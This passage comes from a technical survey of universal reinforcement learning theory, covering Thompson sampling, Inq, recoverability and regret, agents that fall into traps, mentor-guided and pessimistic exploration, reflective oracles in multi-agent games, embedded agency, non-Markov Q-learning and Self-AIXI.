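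Thompson sampling also helps with the action that may start to give reward at an unknown step. The Bayes-optimal agent gave up on this action after a failed try at step 10, when the chance that it would ever give reward fell to 1/12. Thompson sampling tries the action again whenever it draws an environment in which the action already gives reward. The chance of such a draw rises towards 1/12 as time passes without a test, so another test is certain to come eventually. After a failed test at step 1,000, a draw at step 2,000 has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a new test. The agent therefore tests the action less and less often but never stops.

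### Why Thompson sampling works

For deterministic environments, one can see why by sorting the possible draws into three kinds:

| Environment drawn | What the agent experiences | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Its optimal policy is nearly optimal in $\mu$ too | Close to the best possible reward | Evidence against environments of the third kind |
| Its optimal value is too high | Less reward than it predicts | Evidence against the environment drawn |
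| Its optimal value is too low | Possibly just the reward it predicts | Possibly nothing |

The third kind of environment traps a Bayes-optimal agent. The environment with the threat is of this kind, since it correctly predicts 0.3 for the left lever. An agent that samples environments can discard one of the third kind only by drawing one of the first kind and receiving more reward than the third kind allows. It never stops drawing environments of the first kind, because the true environment is one of them and its weight does not sink to zero. Eventually, the second and third kinds lose their weight.

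This argument is hard to make precise in random environments, so Leike and colleagues used a different proof. Whatever policy an agent follows, the candidates that keep their weight eventually make the same predictions about its results. Thompson sampling's own policy is a random mixture of the candidates' optimal policies. If a candidate has weight 0.1, the agent follows that candidate's optimal policy after one draw in ten. Any difference between the candidates' predictions for that policy therefore also appears in their predictions for the agent's own behaviour, reduced by a factor of at most 100, because the relevant stretch may span two draws. Since the differences vanish for the agent's own behaviour, they must also vanish for the candidate's optimal policy.

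For a typical draw $\rho$, this gives a chain of comparisons, in which $\lesssim$ allows a small error:

$$V_\mu^* = V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\lesssim\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\leq\; V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*} \;\lesssim\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}$$

The first and last steps hold because $\mu$ and $\rho$ nearly agree on both policies. The middle step holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than the optimal policy for $\rho$. The policy the agent drew is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

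### Why the convergence is only in mean

The argument can fail for an untypical draw. The probability of one goes to zero, but the agent may keep making them for ever. The theorem therefore concerns the expected gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})\big] \;\to\; 0$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy. This is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which the gap itself does not converge. Staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can also take a detour, which gives no reward for its first two steps and, in some candidate environments, leads to a better place from some unknown step on. In the true environment, it never does. Whenever the agent draws one of those candidates, it takes the detour. After one step, its best option is to turn back, which is worth 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9.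 Instead, it follows the drawn policy to the end, which is worth at most 0.405. Every detour therefore produces a gap of at least 0.045, and the agent makes infinitely many detours. The expected gap still goes to zero because the detours become ever rarer.

Thompson sampling is thus not strongly asymptotically optimal. Some later papers, including *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call it weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open. Convergence in mean neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. It has the advantage of holding for every discount function, even one whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

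Drawing environments at random, as Thompson sampling does, can also waste reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.95. Of 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and gets 0.05 less per step than the best lever would give. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers that give nothing, on average, before it finds the best one. It does better in the very long run, but its expected discounted reward is much lower.

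Leike and colleagues point out a way to reduce this loss when the class contains the mixture $\xi$ itself. If $\xi$ has a prior weight close to 1, most draws lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour, and the few remaining draws still provide the exploration the theorem requires.

### Inq: exploration that fades but never stops

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues answered a question open since 2011, whether any policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

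Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$. An expedition is the plan for $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step, the agent takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V_{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain the agent expected when the expedition began. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Up to $m$ expeditions of length $m$ can be under way at once, each with a different starting step, and the first term keeps all these probabilities from adding up to more than 1. In the lever example, with $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition alone gives a chance of about 7% per step of pulling the right lever.

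The agent never commits to a whole expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it must decide to continue three separate times, each with probability at most 1/36. This is very inefficient, but if the agent did commit, its value would drop again at the start of every long expedition, as Thompson sampling's does on its detours.

Like the argument for BayesExp, the proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. If the expected gain from an expedition of length $m$ stayed above some fixed amount, Inq would complete it again and again and gain infinite information, which is impossible if the prior has finite entropy. (Inq's prior weights, $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ up to a constant, shrink slightly faster than AIXI's to keep the entropy finite.) So the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once even the most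 informative plan of a given length would teach the agent almost nothing, the agent's predictions for all other plans of that length must be nearly accurate too. With a bounded horizon, it can then pick a nearly optimal policy.

In the up-and-down environments, Inq escapes the 2011 impossibility theorem in the same way as the earlier coin-tossing agent. Until it tests a long run of down presses, Inq gives some weight to the possibility that the run has become worthwhile. The chance of another run therefore stays above a positive lower bound, and the run eventually happens. This bound gets smaller after each failure, so the expected reward lost to exploring shrinks towards zero.

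A simpler rule, exploring at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, can fail. Across all the steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent explores only once on average, so it may never discover an opportunity that appears only on those steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* instead uses a fixed rate of exploration, which causes a small permanent loss.

Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that strong optimality is impossible with an unbounded horizon, because the agent may start to give weight to the distant future faster than it can learn about it. They also compared approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with one hidden source of reward, averaging over 50 runs. The three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling fell behind on a 20 × 20 grid. It often drew an environment whose reward lay more than six steps away, beyond its planning horizon, and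 then moved at random instead of visiting new cells.

### Recoverability: when optimality in the limit means low regret

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current history, whereas regret compares it with a policy that was well informed from the start. Leike and colleagues connected the two with a condition they call recoverability. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

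$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \;\to\; 0$$

One agent has acted optimally up to step $t$, and another has followed the worst possible policy. If both act optimally from then on, the difference between their future values must go to zero as $t$ grows. This condition replaces the assumption that an MDP is communicating, and it does not require states.

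Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. The lock that rewards left, right, left is an example. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has always pressed right has a future value of 0.43, while one that has acted optimally has 0.47 or 0.53, depending on its last press. This difference never shrinks, so the lock is not recoverable, even though the agent misses only one reward through its mistake. If the horizon grows without limit, one reward becomes negligible, and the lock is recoverable. The same holds for every finite POMDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

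The theorem assumes a recoverable environment and positive, decreasing discount weights, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Under these assumptions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

The proof makes two comparisons. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent does nearly as well as the best policy from its own history. Recoverability means that this is nearly as good as the best policy from an ideal history. Together they show that the agent's discounted future reward is at most slightly below that of any other policy. Suppose the difference is below $\varepsilon$ from step $t_0$ on. A lemma then turns this into a bound on the average loss per step, without discounting, over the first $m$ steps:

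$$\frac{R_m}{m} \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \frac{t_0}{m} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

If $m$ = 1,000,000, $t_0$ = 10,000, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the weights are $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, then the horizon at step $m$ is about 9,200 steps and the regret is at most about 29,000, or 3% of the steps. The theorem does not specify how large $t_0$ is, so it gives no rate of learning.

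Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have high regret, because it discounts future rewards. Suppose it can receive a reward of 0.6 on every step, or 1 now and 0.4 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second option has a discounted average reward of 0.7, so the agent takes it and loses 0.2 on every later step.

### Why an agent that tries everything ends up in a trap

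Asymptotic optimality gives agents no reason to avoid traps, and neither does a bound on the number of suboptimal steps, as Lattimore and colleagues acknowledged. In 2020 Cohen, Hutter and Catt proved that asymptotic optimality drives agents towards traps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps from there causes the event with at least some fixed positive probability. For example, a fatal fall is accessible if the agent keeps passing a cliff. The theorem assumes that the true environment is no heaven, meaning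 that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 again and again.

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent jumps off the cliff only three times, survives, and never jumps again, although it keeps passing the cliff. Consider an identical environment except that the fourth jump leads to reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent behaves the same way in it because it never makes the fourth jump. Each time it passes the cliff, its value is clearly below the 1 it would get by jumping. This gap never closes, so the agent is not strongly optimal. An induction extends the argument from single actions to plans of any length.

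If each jump is fatal with probability 0.1, the chance of surviving 44 jumps is below 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The agent can escape destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen, Hutter and Catt call this incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act. A fence along the cliff would not be enough if the agent could take it down, because it would eventually try that too. Nearly the same result holds for a weakly optimal agent, but only for dangers it meets on a lasting fraction of all steps.

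The assumption about heaven still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, and the theorem holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without that assumption. More importantly, the theorem does not specify when the disaster happens. An agent can be cautious for its first trillion steps and still be asymptotically optimal, so the result does not show that every such agent is dangerous within a realistic lifetime.

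Cohen, Hutter and Catt write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it. AIXI, by contrast, may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk, and the three consider this reasonable given their theorem.

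### Letting a mentor explore

They proposed the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor, perhaps a human. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose the action. It decides when to ask much as Inq decides when to explore, based on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally.

With a bounded horizon, the probability of asking goes to zero, and in the limit the agent's value is at least the mentor's:

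$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\Big(V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\Big) \;\geq\; 0$$

Mentee eventually predicts correctly what would happen under its own policy and under the mentor's. It picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so it cannot keep choosing one that is worse than the mentor's. In the lever example, a mentor who occasionally pulls the right-hand lever shows Mentee that the threat is false. If the mentor always pulls the left one, the theorem guarantees only 0.3.

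The researchers tested an approximation in a 10 × 10 grid where stepping into a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

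A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen, Hutter and Catt think this is better when the mentor can recognise the danger. But some dangerous plans may be so complicated that a mentor would neither carry them out nor recognise them. Only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own judgement, it may still mistake a fatal action for a good one.

### Pessimism about the untried

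In another 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter addressed this weakness with a pessimistic agent. The agent considers the most probable environments, including enough of them for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent is 99% sure that a new action gives 1 per step and 1% sure that it is a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent tries the new action. A pessimistic agent with a threshold of 99.5% has to consider the trap, so it takes the safe action. If the threshold is only 95%, it ignores the trap and tries the new action.

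Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the environment class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers need not list the events they want to prevent. For any such event, the class contains an environment that matches the true one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. Nothing in the agent's experience is evidence against this environment, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers it possible and avoids the event. The dogmatic prior deters AIXI in the same way, but here the designers want the effect.

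Such an agent hardly explores on its own, so it too occasionally lets a mentor act. It also eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. In the lever example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent settles for 0.3 per step until the mentor pulls the right lever.

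## 2015 to 2026: When the environment contains other agents or the agent itself

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true environment belongs to the agent's class. This assumption fails for AIXI when the environment contains a second AIXI. The second agent's actions are harder to compute than any environment in the first agent's class, so an environment whose percepts depend on those actions lies outside the class, and the first agent's predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

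AIXI's own hardware causes the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. But if a robot's computer could run AIXI, the world would contain an AIXI.

A more powerful agent with a larger class has the same difficulty. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

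### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already encountered this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows the payoffs and sees everyone's actions but does not know the others' policies, so it starts with a prior over them and plays Bayes-optimally. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium if every player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual policies, a condition known as a "grain of truth". In such an equilibrium, each player earns within ε of the most it could against the others' policies.

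A standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let policy $\pi_t$ cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The class contains $\pi_t$ for every $t$, and $\pi_\infty$, which never defects first. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player expects the other to cooperate now. The other will start defecting at the next step with probability $p$, and otherwise will never defect first. Defecting now gives a discounted total of $3 + 9 = 12$, while continuing to cooperate until the other defects gives $20 - 9.9p$. The player should therefore defect first only if $p$ is above about 0.81. Whatever the prior, the best reply is to cooperate up to some step and then defect, which is also a policy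 in the class. Two such players end up cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Adding a single policy, such as tit for tat, can break this. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. After a round in which both defected, a player who gives enough weight to tit for tat should cooperate once to get the other player to cooperate again. Neither tit for tat nor any $\pi_t$ does this, so the best reply is now outside the class. One could add it, but that would change the priors and therefore the best replies.

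The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class. The class of all policies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. The class of computable policies is countable, but a best reply to a mixture of all of them need not be computable, so it may fall outside the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that works.

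### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced so that players could be an ordinary part of each other's environment. The oracle answers questions about whether a program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. $T$ may toss coins and consult the same oracle. A halting oracle, by contrast, answers questions only about programs that have no access to it.

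The definition lets the oracle answer at random when $p$ equals the true probability, which avoids a contradiction that self-reference would otherwise cause. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the true answer would be yes and the oracle would have to give it every time, making $q = 1$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $q = 0$. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

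The oracle has the same freedom with programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7. Between those values it may answer either way. If its answers switch at 0.6, it has in effect assigned half of the missing probability to each output. Repeated questions can locate the switching point, so every program gets probabilities that add up to 1, which avoids the problems caused by semimeasures.

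Leike and colleagues proved that such an oracle does not solve the halting problem, and that some reflective oracles are limit computable. At level $k$, the construction uses only the first $k$ questions, rounds each answer probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and runs every program in those questions for $k$ steps, so it can check for contradictions in finite time. The search then extends the table of answers to $k+1$ questions, or backtracks if no consistent extension exists. Each level has only finitely many tables, so every entry eventually stops changing.

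### A class that contains its own Bayes-optimal policies

The class of all environments that programs can generate with access to one fixed reflective oracle includes every computable environment. One can list the class program by program because the oracle fills in any missing probability. The Bayesian mixture over the class also belongs to it, since another program with the oracle can generate the mixture.

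The best policy also needs only the oracle, which deals with the ties between actions that make exact optimality uncomputable for ordinary programs. Suppose the agent has actions α and β. One can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V^*(h\alpha) - V^*(h\beta) + 1\big)$$

where $V^*(h\alpha)$ is the value of taking α after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The agent asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

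A program with the oracle can therefore run the Bayes-optimal policy for this class. It can also run a computable game in which other players use such policies, so the class contains the environment that each player faces. For an AIXI built on this class, an environment containing other agents of its own kind is one of the possible environments. This reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is easier to compute than AIXI is known to be, because some reflective oracles are limit computable.

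### Known games

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies, but Wyeth and colleagues found that the paper had neither proved this nor constructed the required class of policies. Their proof constructs one policy from this class. The policy gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other policy in the class gives it, and each player uses it to predict every opponent. Bayesian players in a computable repeated game with known payoffs then approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, even if they do not know that the others are Bayesian. This corrects a claim in the 2016 paper.

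Matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each choose side α or β of a penny. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and player 2 gets it if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose each side with probability 1/2. A Bayesian normally has no reason to randomise, yet very short-sighted players in this construction learn to do approximately that.

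Earlier theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that a class of policies cannot combine four attractive properties in games of this kind. The new class lacks one of them. To have it, the class would need to contain, for every randomised policy, a deterministic counterpart whose actions the randomised policy always takes with at least some fixed probability. If all programs are numbered, a policy can ask the oracle at step $t$ what program $t$ would do and then do the opposite. This policy has no such counterpart, because every deterministic policy in the class has a number, and the two must differ at the step with that number.

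Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that after small random changes to the payoffs, two actions almost never have exactly equal values. Rational players then stop randomising, and in matching pennies they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can adjust the mixture until the values are exactly equal. The result therefore depends on the oracle maintaining this delicate equality.

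### Unknown games

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeats α, α, β forever and player 2 always plays α. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Each has a dogmatic prior under which leaving its routine very probably ends all reward, so neither ever deviates. Player 1 could win every round against player 2's routine by always playing α, and player 2 could win every round against player 1's by repeating β, β, α.

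If player 2 knew the payoffs, it would know that it could win half of its rounds against any opponent by tossing a coin, so no belief about player 1 could make it settle for winning only a third. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues explain that a player in a known repeated game can be wrong only about how others would react to actions it never takes, while a player in an unknown game can also be wrong about the rewards.

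Thompson sampling removes this obstacle because it keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues showed that the policy is computable with the oracle, so a game in which every player uses Thompson sampling is in the class. Each player's expected shortfall from its best reply then goes to zero. For example, once the expected shortfall is below 0.001 for each of two players, the chance that either falls short by 0.05 or more is at most 4%. For every ε > 0, the probability that all players are within ε of their best replies approaches 1, so they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the players don't know at the start that anyone else exists. With a limit-computable oracle, their policies are also limit computable.

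The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. They also do not learn to respond well in situations that never arise. Players who have ruined one another's prospects can still count as playing an ε-Nash equilibrium, just as a trapped agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

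The assumption that all players share one reflective oracle is harder to defend. Oracles can differ in how they resolve ties and programs that never halt, and players can reason about one another only if they agree on these choices. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for humans, but suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also leave open whether reflective oracles are the only natural solution.

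### What goes wrong if AIXI predicts its own actions

AIXI takes its actions as given inputs and does not model where they come from. An obvious way to model the agent as part of the world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI.

They proved that its predictor can fail in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next reward equalling the action just taken. As the series of correct rewards grows, the probability the predictor assigns to the whole series goes to zero, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture always assigns it at least the prior weight of this environment.

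Joint AIXI's predictor differs in counting the agent's own actions as evidence, so it gives more weight to programs that predicted those actions well, even if they are worse at predicting rewards. Since no program in the class can generate joint AIXI's behaviour, the usual guarantee for the whole sequence does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed that an adversary chooses the actions. It is unknown whether joint AIXI itself would ever choose a sequence as damaging as the adversary's.

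Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed, partly solves the problem. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions are. Whether this also holds for random environments is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt it.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, and the world can change any of them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to include every problem that arises when an agent is part of its world, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

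### Actions as evidence about other agents

Meulemans and colleagues also predict actions and percepts together, but they start from a class that contains the agent. Their hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts, and $\rho$ is the mixture of all universes. When the agent takes an action, Bayes' rule changes their weights:

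$$w_\lambda(h_{<t}a_t) = w_\lambda(h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

In AIXI, only percepts change the weights, but here the agent's own choice can also be evidence about the world, including how similar agents are likely to choose.

This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Whatever the copy does, defecting yields 1 more reward than cooperating, so causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends defection. Evidential decision theory evaluates each action by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it. The copy makes the same choice, so one should expect a reward of 2 after cooperating and 1 after defecting. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities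 and do not easily represent interventions.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the next reward. Each begins with probability $\alpha$ that the other is its copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does so too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

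$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

because two independent policies would both have had to defect $k$ times, while for copies one such policy is enough. Cooperating costs 1, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2. The agent should therefore cooperate if doing so raises its estimate of the other's chance of cooperating by more than 1/2. A copy always matches its choice and an independent player does not react to it, so the increase is exactly $\beta_k$.

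Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, $m_3$ is 13% and $m_4$ is 7%. The probability of facing a copy is 46% after three rounds and 61% after four, so both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. But if policies that always answer defection with defection had a prior weight of 20%, the probability would never exceed 36%, and both agents would defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior favours a large $\alpha$, since describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that such a prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. The strength of that link still depends on the prior, and in the example this strength determines whether the agents cooperate.

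If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and rule out no finite history, the agents converge in repeated games to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then plays a best reply to its own beliefs, treating its own actions as evidence, and what happens nearly matches those beliefs. Mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium if each agent believes that the other cooperates exactly when it does itself. But two agents who always cooperate never test what would follow a defection, so the belief that keeps them cooperating could be false. Judging such beliefs from outside requires specifying how the agents' policies depend on one another, which the paper's objective version of the equilibrium takes as given.

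To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles to universes in their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. They also proposed an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and proved that it exists. It is a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. Like a reflective oracle, it lets agents that all rely on it predict one another consistently, and it belongs to a theory of ideal agents.

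Even in this framework, the Bayes-optimal agent does not fully treat itself as part of the world. It learns to predict its own actions but ignores those predictions when it plans, and assumes it will take the best action at every later step. Its plan would not account for damage to its computer that would make it act differently. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that look only a few steps ahead and rely on their self-predictions for everything after that.

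## 2018 to 2026: Agents that learn values or their own behaviour instead of planning

All the agents described so far that have proofs of optimality in general environments use an explicit model to predict which percepts would follow their actions, then choose a policy from those predictions. Much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that it does neither. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much reward an action leads to without predicting what the agent will see next. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments remained an open problem until 2026. Two earlier results had come close to solving it. One showed that Q-learning can work without Markov states, and the other showed that an agent can replace most of its planning with predictions of its own behaviour.

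### Q-learning when the states are not Markov

After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, a Q-learning agent changes one entry in its table of estimates $q(s,a)$:

$$q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks with each visit to the entry, for example as $1/n$ at the $n$th visit. (The formula leaves out the usual scaling of values to between 0 and 1.)

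The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that $s$ and $a$ determine the probabilities of $r$ and $s'$. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) replaces this with a weaker condition. The agent starts with a map from histories to finitely many states. The map must meet Hutter's earlier condition for merging histories with $\varepsilon = 0$, which means that histories sharing a state have exactly the same optimal values $Q^*(h,a)$. If rewards are bounded and every state stays reachable whatever the agent does, the table of Q-values converges to $Q^*$.

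In an MDP, each update moves the estimates, on average, towards a target given by a fixed formula. Here the formula depends on the history, so it can change from one step to the next. But every version shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$ and leaves the true values $Q^*$ unchanged, so all the updates pull towards $Q^*$, and the random errors average out as the learning rate falls. The condition is also necessary, because a table with one entry per state and action cannot hold two values in one entry.

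One of their test problems has no finite set of Markov states, even hidden ones. An agent repeatedly enters one of two keys into a machine. The machine is in one of three states, depending on whether it has just rejected no keys, one key, or at least two in a row, and the state determines which key is correct. The machine accepts a correct key with a probability equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, or 1% if that share is lower. The chance of moving between states therefore depends on the whole history.

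The rewards cancel this effect exactly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct key in the first state gives a reward of $2.1 - 1.8p$. If $p$ is 0.5, the reward is 1.2 and the discounted future is worth 1.8. If $p$ is 0.1, the reward is 1.92 and the discounted future is worth 1.08. The total is 3 in both cases. Q-learning found the right values on average over 50 runs.

Few natural environments would meet this condition. Even the lock that rewards left, right, left fails it if the state is just the last press, although an agent needs no other memory to alternate between the buttons. Pressing left after right earns a reward only if the press before right was also left. When presses are random, this happens half of the time, so an agent that learns from them finds the best policy but expects only half the reward that policy earns.

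Majeed and Hutter left open what happens when the optimal values in a state are only nearly equal. They note that Q-learning can diverge when it approximates values, and merging nearly equal values is a form of approximation. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges, though not necessarily to $Q^*$. It also cites a result that, for agents that use a fixed window of recent observations as the state, the limit is nearly optimal if older observations soon become irrelevant to inferring the hidden state.

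The agent also needs a suitable map. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, had already proposed learning the map together with the values, by minimising the errors in the Q-learning formula plus a penalty for the number of parameters. Many practical systems instead compress the history with a recurrent neural network. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) analyse this case in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*.

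### Self-AIXI: improving on its own predicted behaviour

AIXI plans from scratch at every step. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero reuse some of their planning by training a neural network to predict the moves their search recommends. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, an ideal agent based on this principle.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

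$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega_\pi(h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

The weight $\omega_\pi$ rises when policy $\pi$ predicts the agent's own actions well. At each step the agent takes

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a)$$

which is the action with the highest value if the agent afterwards behaves as it predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, but this one has only a single maximum.

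The earlier machine with two buttons and a lamp illustrates this. Suppose the agent knows the machine and expects to choose its second press by coin toss. Starting with L is then worth 0.225 and starting with R 0.25, so it presses R. When the lamp lights up, it compares the buttons again and picks the better one, so it earns 0.41 on average rather than the expected 0.25. If it plays the game repeatedly, $\zeta$ learns to predict these better second presses, and the estimated value of R rises towards 0.41.

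Catt and colleagues proved that, in every environment of the class, Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI under the mixture goes to zero:

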